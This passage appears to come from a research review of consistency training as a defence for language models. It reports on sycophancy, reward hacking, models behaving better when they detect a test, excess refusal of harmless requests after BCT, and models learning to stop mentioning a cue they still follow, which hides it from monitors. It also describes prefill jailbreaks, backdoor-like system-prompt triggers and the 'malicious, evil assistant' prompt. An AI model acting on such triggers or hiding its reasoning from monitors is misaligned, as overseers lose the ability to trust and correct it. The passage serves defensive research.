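In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) added two more internal targets. Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention lets a token draw information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the activity m inside the second part:

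L_MLPCT = mean of [1 − cos(m(x′), m(x))].

Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares how a token divides its attention among other tokens. If P and Q are the divisions for the two prompts and M is their average,

L_AttCT = mean of [½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)].

If a token splits its attention 90% to 10% after the plain prompt and 50% to 50% after the altered one, this measure is about 0.10. It is 0 for identical splits and never exceeds 0.69.

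The three internal methods changed the model in similar ways. In a middle layer of Gemma-3-4B, the average shifts they caused had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with one another, while BCT's shift was nearly at right angles to theirs. Irpan and colleagues had found a similar contrast. As BCT made a model's answers more consistent, the hidden states for the two prompts moved further apart, so a model can learn to give consistent answers without its hidden states becoming more alike.

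### Fewer jailbreaks and more refusals

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger Google model. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. Gemma 3 27B resisted 67.8% of wrong suggestions before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. Gemini already resisted 86.0% before training, so it had less room to improve. It reached 89.2% after BCT and 86.7% after ACT.

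The jailbreak training set for each model contained 830 to 1,330 harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when a jailbreak was added. The table gives ASR on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, and the share of harmless requests that the model answered. The harmless requests come from WildJailbreak and are designed to look harmful.

| Model | ASR before | BCT | ACT | Harmless answered before | BCT | ACT |
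|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% | 95.2% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% | 98.1% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% | 97.1% | 89.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

BCT blocked far more jailbreaks than ACT, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would fix most of BCT's excess refusals. ACT left more than half of the attacks working on three of the models. It hardly changed refusals on the first set of harmless requests, but on a second set of 86, it lowered the share that Gemini answered from 89.5% to 81.4%. CROW, which needs no examples of jailbreaks, had more than halved the success of one attack on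 Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Using the model's own answers as targets helps preserve its accuracy. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers written by the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. With BCT, it fell only to 89.1%.

Gautam and colleagues obtained nearly opposite results. Averaged over five models, BCT left 95% of the sycophancy effect on MMLU questions in place, while the three internal methods left 3% to 10%. BCT also had almost no effect on jailbreaks. On Gemma-3-27B, the ClearHarm ASR was 49% before BCT and 51% after, whereas Irpan and colleagues had used BCT to cut it from 76.4% to 11.0% on the same model. AttCT reduced Gemma's ASR from 49% to 24% but raised Qwen3-4B's from 6% to 27%.

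The amount of training may explain much of the disagreement over BCT. Gautam and colleagues trained a small set of LoRA weights for 500 steps on jailbreaks, while Irpan and colleagues retrained all the attention weights and searched for the best learning rate. A weak result for BCT in the newer experiments is therefore poor evidence that the method cannot work.

### Training on the model's current answers

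BCT fixes its target answers before training begins, so the model studies good answers but gets no correction on the ones it would actually write. On-policy consistency training (OPCT), which Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, introduced, has the model answer the altered prompt afresh at every step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain prompt and scores each token of that answer. Training reduces

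Σ_t [log π_θ(y_t | x′, y_<t) − log π₀(y_t | x, y_<t)],

where π_θ gives the current model's probabilities and π₀ the frozen copy's. Suppose the user suggests option C, and the model writes C with a probability of 0.8. If the frozen copy, which never saw the suggestion, gives C a probability of 0.1, this token contributes log 8, or 2.08, and training makes it less likely.

On average over three models, OPCT cut the rate at which the model gave the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. Han and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on the jailbreak defences. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended one. The attackers succeeded on about 97% of harmful requests against undefended models. Against BCT they succeeded on 12% with Qwen3-4B and 4% with Qwen3-8B, and against OPCT on 0% and 1%. (The paper's abstract gives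 BCT an average defence rate of 87%, but these results imply about 95%.)

BCT and OPCT defended gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, about equally well, but jailbreak training with BCT reduced the model's scores on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions to below 10%. OPCT preserved much more of the model's ability, but it needs more computation because the model has to write new answers throughout training.

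The frozen copy can also receive more information than the model in training. In one experiment, Han and colleagues gave the frozen copy a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes. The model in training saw only a request for a toddler's snack recipe and learned to mention the danger unprompted. On new topics, OPCT taught this behaviour better than ordinary fine-tuning in two of three models and equally well in the third.

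### Why internal methods fail on prefilled answers

Some services let the user write the start of the model's answer. An attacker can ask for something harmful, supply an opening such as "Sure, here is how to", and let the model continue. Gautam and colleagues, who call this a prefill attack, tested consistency training against it with 50 harmful requests.

The prefilled words come after the request, and later tokens cannot change the hidden states or attention patterns of earlier ones. ACT, MLPCT and AttCT compare the model's internal activity on the request, which is therefore the same in both versions, so their losses start at zero and the model learns nothing from them. BCT can work because it trains the model's predictions at the positions where the prefilled words have an effect.

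Before training, the prefilled opening raised the rate of harmful compliance by 52 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B and by 36 on Gemma-3-27B. BCT reduced both increases to zero, while AttCT left them at 46 and 36 points. ACT left Llama's increase at 50 points and raised Gemma's to 80, and a zero loss cannot explain Gemma's result. BCT's training data for this test also included some ordinary refusals, so consistency training may not account for the whole reduction.

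### System prompts that become triggers

The case closest to a backdoor arises when a developer tries to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. In the best-known example, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

Developers can reduce this effect with inoculation prompting. They add a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the user's message), such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant," to each bad example in the training data. Because the instruction accounts for the bad behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to behave badly without it. Developers leave the instruction out after training. This method lets them use data that teaches something useful alongside the bad behaviour.

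*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models treated in this way behaved well by default, but the system prompt "You are evil" brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also did so, to a lesser degree. A security researcher would say that such a model has a backdoor, with the system prompt as a trigger that the developer planted by accident.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same pattern after several treatments that had seemed to work. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and asked them open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. The prompts either contained no cue or resembled the bad training data.

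| Training data | Cue in the test prompt | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Instruction to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1: same mixture | Same instruction | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | Note about preparing material for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

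All three models would have passed a standard safety test without the cue. Training on harmless chat after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time when the cue was present.

Inoculation can also create a trigger that produces the unwanted behaviour more often than training without inoculation does. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the training data. They repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without this prompt at test time, models from nine of ten runs almost never gave the name, but restoring it raised the rate to nearly 100%. An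 instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring the name back. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", models from some runs never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time.

A developer would therefore struggle to list every trigger in advance. Having the model write the bad examples itself reduces the problem but does not remove it. In a test with false trivia answers, restoring the inoculation prompt made GPT-4.1 misaligned 11.6% of the time when it had been trained on its own answers, and 21.6% when another model had written them.

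### Using BCT to remove the trigger

Gautam and colleagues used BCT to remove this kind of trigger from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They first fine-tuned each model on harmful advice about extreme sports, finance or medicine. An inoculation prompt described the model as giving risky advice on that subject but being otherwise helpful and harmless.

The inoculated sports models were almost never misaligned without the prompt. With it, they gave misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time. To repair a model, the researchers

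1. collected 200 of its answers to questions without the inoculation prompt;
2. put the inoculation prompt back in front of the same questions;
3. trained the model for one pass to give the original answers despite the prompt.

With the prompt present, the repair reduced misalignment by 96% to 100% in all three sports models, bringing it close to zero. It also worked on the financial and medical models. Training instead on 200 ordinary instructions removed only part of the misalignment, so most of the improvement came from pairing the prompt with good answers. The repair still worked when the researchers discarded target answers that looked misaligned, which left about 126 pairs.

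Because removing the exact wording of a trigger would achieve little if a paraphrase still worked, Gautam and colleagues tried 17 other system prompts. Some reworded the original instruction, and others only hinted at it, for example by telling the model to talk like an extreme-sports professional speaking to a friend and skip the disclaimers. The sports models gave misaligned answers at most 3% of the time with each of these prompts. For the other two subjects, the rate was at most 4% with every prompt except one.

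The exception was the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which still produced misaligned answers about 11% to 17% of the time. This prompt is a direct instruction to behave badly, and the models followed it 60% of the time on average before any fine-tuning. The remaining misalignment therefore probably comes more from ordinary instruction-following than from a leftover trigger.

The repair could also teach a model to ignore system prompts in general. A company that tells a model to be brief, or to discuss only the company's products, needs the model to comply. Gautam and colleagues found almost no change on tests of general ability, but those tests don't measure whether a model still follows legitimate system prompts. A better test would give the repaired models a range of harmless system prompts and check that they follow them.

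This repair resembles "exact purification", a benchmark method in which Min, Qin and colleagues trained models on correctly labelled triggered images. Defenders can seldom use that method because they lack the trigger, but here the developer wrote it. Backdoors were also slow to return after exact purification. Retraining the repaired language models on a few bad examples would show whether BCT has the same advantage or only suppresses the behaviour.

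### Transfer between threats

If training a model to resist one misleading cue also helped it resist others, a defender could train on known threats and gain some protection against unknown ones. Gautam and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-27B with sycophancy, jailbreaks, prefill attacks and conversations in which a user keeps rejecting the model's answers. Over 20 rounds of "that's not right", the model's replies expressed increasing frustration, which another model scored from 0 to 10. The researchers trained the model to stay calm by pairing these long exchanges with the answers it gave when asked only once.

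The paper labels lower numbers as better throughout the table. The sycophancy column gives the share of the original effect that remains.

| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreak ASR | Frustration | Prefill effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, with MLPCT | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks, with BCT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Calm under rejection, with BCT | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

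This table lists jailbreak success as rising from 0.49 to 0.87 after training for calm, but these figures are probably refusal rates, in which case the training made the model safer. Neil Shah, one of the researchers, had earlier reported that the model refused 49% of ClearHarm attacks before this training and 87% afterwards, and the paper's more detailed results also present 0.49 and 0.87 as refusal rates. The starting figure can't settle the question because a model that refuses about half of the attacks also complies with about half. Gautam and colleagues explain the reported rise in jailbreak success by saying that a model trained to stay calm and keep helping will also keep helping with dangerous requests.

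Jailbreak training is also puzzling because it cut sycophancy by more than half and frustration by more than four fifths without teaching the model to resist the jailbreaks in the test. Jailbreak ASR ended at 0.51, slightly above where it started. Some of the benefit may come from fine-tuning in general. In the tests of calm training, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions alone lowered frustration on maths puzzles from 4.50 to 3.20 and raised the refusal rate from 49% to 65%.

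The improvements against prefill attacks are also doubtful. The table gives Gemma's starting point as 0.52, but the paper's separate prefill results give 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.36 for Gemma. Against a starting point of 0.36, two of the three kinds of training made almost no difference, and training for calm made the model slightly worse.

Transfer failed more clearly in other cases. Sycophancy training raised the frustration score from 4.50 to 5.91. Training for calm made the model 14.4 percentage points more susceptible to a misleading argument in the prompt. Shah suggests that the model had learned to engage with other views when it should have rejected them. Because different cues can require different responses, a defender cannot assume that training against one threat will help with the rest.

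### What the defender has to know

CROW needs only clean instructions, and BEEAR needs examples of the unwanted behaviour. Consistency training needs examples of the cue, because every altered prompt has to contain the cue. Developers can easily get examples for sycophancy, which follows familiar patterns, and for jailbreaks, which people share online, but they have to guess what a trigger hidden by an attacker looks like.

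The guess need not match the cue exactly. BCT generalised from an inoculation prompt to its paraphrases, and from a user's suggestions to a black square used as a cue. But nobody in these experiments trained a model on one kind of cue and then tested it on a planted trigger such as "BadMagic". There is no obvious reason why training a model to disregard opinions would also make it disregard a nonsense word that an attacker trained it to obey.

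A developer who suspects a particular batch of training data can make a better guess at the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues' triggers all shared some feature with the bad examples, such as subject, format or system prompt. The developer could add features of the suspect data to plain prompts and train the model to answer the altered prompts as it answers the plain ones. Africa and Mani warn in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that consistency training can also entrench bad behaviour, so the plain answers would still need to be good.

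## Consistency in a model that is already misaligned

Consistency training copies a model's behaviour from one context to another, so it helps only if the copied behaviour is good. Backdoored models usually behave well on clean inputs because the attacker wants them to pass ordinary tests. A model that flatters or deceives people in ordinary conversation has no good behaviour to copy, and it may already behave the same way in every context.

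### The case for consistency as a general aim

Ordinary training judges each answer by itself. A flattering reply can look reasonable alone, and the fault shows only when someone compares it with the model's reply to a user with the opposite opinion. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore argue for scoring answers in groups. For two prompts x₁ and x₂ with answers y₁ and y₂, the score is

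φ = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] − 1,

where R is a relation between the prompts and S is the relation that should then hold between the answers. The score is −1 if the prompts are related and the answers break the rule, and 0 otherwise. For sycophancy, R holds when two prompts ask the same question but reveal different opinions, and S holds when the answers have the same meaning.

Other choices of R and S cover other faults. For example, they can require a model that accepts a statement to reject whatever contradicts it. Pres and colleagues extend the idea to a model's descriptions of itself, so a model that claims 80% accuracy on maths questions should get about 80% of them right. Most of these rules need no human-written answers, and checking whether two answers agree is often easier than writing a good one.

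The score alone doesn't favour good behaviour, since two wrong answers that agree score 0, just as two right ones do. Pres and colleagues therefore propose training for consistency alongside an ordinary objective that rewards good answers. They also warn that a model could avoid contradicting itself by becoming too cautious to be useful.

### What consistency training copies

Suppose one model behaves well in 70% of contexts and another in only 30%. A simple form of consistency training might compare a model's behaviour in three random contexts and train it to follow the majority. If training succeeds, each round changes the share of good behaviour from p to 3p² − 2p³. The first model improves from 70% to 78% and then 88%, while the second falls from 30% to 22% and then 12%. Both models become more consistent, but the second does so by behaving badly in more contexts.

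The developer can change this result by choosing which context to copy from. Copying from a context where the model behaves well would improve both models, even the one that usually behaves badly. BCT and ACT copy from the plain prompt, so the developer has to know that the model behaves well on plain prompts. With a backdoor, the developer can check this by reading some of the model's answers to them.

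Those checks are less reassuring for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. If it classifies both prompts in every training pair as tests, it will behave well on both, and training will have no inconsistency to correct. The safety training in *Sleeper Agents* had a similar gap because it never used the prompts that made the models misbehave.

### Seven methods and four kinds of misalignment

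Africa and Mani tested consistency training on models that they had deliberately misaligned. They write the general training loss as

L = E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))],

where τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting or sampling prompt x, f is the output or internal state to be matched, and d measures the difference. They define a model's risk as its average probability of giving a misaligned answer. A method amplifies misalignment if it raises this risk by more than a chosen margin, and suppresses it if it lowers the risk by more than that margin.

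They used fine-tuning to plant four faults in seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

- Reward hacking: the model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases.
- Emergent misalignment: training on risky financial advice makes the model behave badly in general.
- Spurious correlation: the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions "ambiance".
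- Sycophancy: the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. About 20 training examples, in which the user was always right, were enough to teach this.

In five of the seven methods, Africa and Mani fine-tuned the model on data it had produced itself. One of these methods sampled three answers to each prompt and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Another prompted the model to improve its own draft. The remaining two of the seven methods were BCT and ACT.

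The changes below are averages, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion parameters. The last column covers all seven methods and includes some larger models.

| Fault | Rate before | Change, five self-labelling methods | Change, BCT | Change, ACT | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 | 72% |
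| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 | 25% |

Reward hacking and sycophancy started at almost the same rate, but one increased and the other decreased. The majority example is therefore too simple, since it predicts that both would increase.

The large changes after BCT and ACT are hard to interpret because the resulting models scored only 26% and 28% on MMLU, little better than guessing. A model that can no longer do a task may also be unable to exploit it. The loss of ability could also explain the rise in sycophancy, since a model that cannot solve the maths problem cannot correct the user.

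Africa and Mani offer another explanation. Irpan and colleagues found that both methods reduced sycophancy, but they had started with models that usually gave good answers to plain prompts. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so their answers to plain prompts were often sycophantic too. But in Africa and Mani's own example, the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without suggesting an answer, so the model has nothing to agree with.

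The self-labelling results are better evidence of entrenchment, though the effect is small and varies widely. The 25% figure somewhat overstates the harm because it counts runs with no change as not improving. Many runs also shared a starting model, so they are not independent, and the results are probably less statistically significant than reported.

### Why some faults grew and others shrank

Africa and Mani prove that if a model's higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, keeping the highest-scoring of k answers increases misalignment, and a larger k increases it further. If higher-scoring answers are less likely to be misaligned, this selection reduces misalignment, and a larger k reduces it further.

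Suppose a model flatters the user in 40% of its answers, and the highest-scoring of three answers is selected. If flattering answers always score highest, the selected answer will be flattering unless all three are honest, so the rate of flattery rises to 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If flattering answers always score lowest, the selected answer will be flattering only when all three are, so the rate falls to 0.4³, or 6%.

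This theorem explains little of what happened in the experiments. In most of them, misalignment varied by less than ten percentage points between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. In a test on reward hacking, using a single answer with no selection worked about as well as choosing among up to 16.

Africa and Mani then fine-tuned models on one of their own answers per prompt, generated by always taking the most probable next token, with no selection among answers. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average, so training on the model's own answers may account for much of the improvement. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points. Selecting or revising answers may therefore be what increases sycophancy, but most of the methods also used more random sampling, which could also be the cause.

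They suggest that consistency training suppresses brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. Reward hacking takes many forms, whereas sycophancy is one simple strategy, agreeing with the user, that works almost everywhere. As evidence, they report that training answers from 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, a fault can vary between models while remaining stable within each.

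The effect of consistency training also depended on the starting model. It raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it by 0.2 points in the version trained to follow instructions. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking fell in none of ten runs and rose by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Larger models may hack rewards more coherently, but ten runs on two closely related models are too few to show this.

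### Can instability reveal deception?

If deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, a defender might detect deception that has no trigger. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) presents evidence that they are less stable. The researchers gave models scenarios with an honest option and a deceptive one, then changed the wording, the punctuation and the order of the options. Honest recommendations rarely changed, but many deceptive ones became honest. STRIP, by contrast, flags answers that are too stable.

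A low rate of deception could produce this asymmetry by itself. Suppose a model chooses the honest option at random 80% of the time, whatever the wording. When the prompts are reworded, about 80% of its deceptive answers would become honest, and about 20% of its honest answers would become deceptive. Repeating each prompt without rewording it would show how many of the changes are random.

A defender could also check whether a model's reasoning is as stable as its final answer. If the reasoning stayed the same while the answer kept changing, something other than the written reasoning might be determining the answer. This would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove deception. *Think Before You Lie* also found that the content of the reasoning did not fully explain why reasoning made models more honest.

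Either test could miss a model that deceives as consistently as an honest model tells the truth. Africa and Mani did not test deceptive alignment, but they expect it to be coherent and goal-directed. If they are right, consistency training might strengthen it.

### Matching rates instead of whole answers

Consistency training can also teach a model to hide a fault. BCT trains the model to copy whole answers that never mention the cue, so the model may learn to stop mentioning the cue while still following it. This would leave less evidence for anyone monitoring the model's reasoning.

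Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, train the model to match only how often it behaves in a certain way. They sample many answers to each prompt and reward each answer to the altered prompt by

r = −(p_x − p_ref)(T − p_x),

where T is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, p_x is the behaviour's rate on the altered prompt, and p_ref is its rate on the plain one. If the model picks the suggested wrong option in 40% of its answers with the cue and 5% without it, each answer that picks the option earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21. Every other answer earns 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. The reward ignores whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

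If the model shows the behaviour in every sample, T and p_x are both 1 and every reward is 0. Rate matching alone would therefore have no effect on a backdoor that works every time, even if the model behaves perfectly on clean prompts.

Imran and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b to resist one cue, an argument for a wrong option, and tested them on that cue and five others. BCT reduced the effect of the training cue more than rate matching did. On the other five cues, the two methods did equally well on Llama, but only rate matching clearly helped gpt-oss. BCT made gpt-oss much more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had attributed to it earlier in the conversation.

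When the cue had changed their answer, both models mentioned it much less often after BCT. A control trained only on plain prompts showed no such drop, so the consistency objective was probably responsible. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any of the five new cues, but it made gpt-oss mention the training cue less.

The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam and were so hard that accuracy was at most about 25%. Many answers were probably guesses, and some may have changed by chance rather than because of the cue. Rate matching also took about four times as much computation as BCT.

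*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) presents a method that directly rewards a model for disclosing a cue's influence. An answer earns 4 points if it follows the cue and the reasoning gives the cue as a reason. It loses 2 points if only one of these is true, and earns 0 if neither is. This reward alone would therefore encourage a model to follow cues openly, which might help a monitor but would not reduce sycophancy.

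### Replies from supporters

Pres and colleagues cite Africa and Mani's finding and do not argue for perfect consistency. They also discuss the worry that stronger demands for consistency could give a model a more stable idea of itself, which might help it recognise when someone is testing it. They reply that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately would be easier to oversee, and might even report an intention to deceive. They add that deception becomes harder to sustain as training covers more related prompts. The strength of this reply depends on how wide the range of prompts is, because a false self-description can match everything a model does in the contexts its developers check.

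Other evidence supports consistency training when the plain behaviour is good. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam and colleagues also studied prompts that list harmless facts about a person, which can lead a model to adopt that person's identity and views. They trained Gemma-3-27B to respond to prompts containing facts about Hitler with the answers it gave without those facts. After BCT, the model no longer adopted any of 44 identities, 43 of which had not appeared in training. David Demitri Africa worked on this paper, the entrenchment study and rate matching, so these results do not come from rival research groups.

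Africa and Mani recommend correcting coherent faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, then retesting the model for misalignment afterwards. In a LessWrong post about rate matching (2026), Imran and colleagues propose that models that behave better in tests than in ordinary use be trained to behave the same in both, even if they then misbehave more in tests, because developers could then measure the problem and train against it.

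They do not yet recommend adding this step to a model's normal training. If the cause of the fault is still present, the model might learn to look consistent only when it recognises that it is being trained or tested for consistency. They suggest instead training a separate copy for consistency and comparing it with the original. A large difference between the two on a safety test would be a reason to check whether the original behaves differently when it detects a test.
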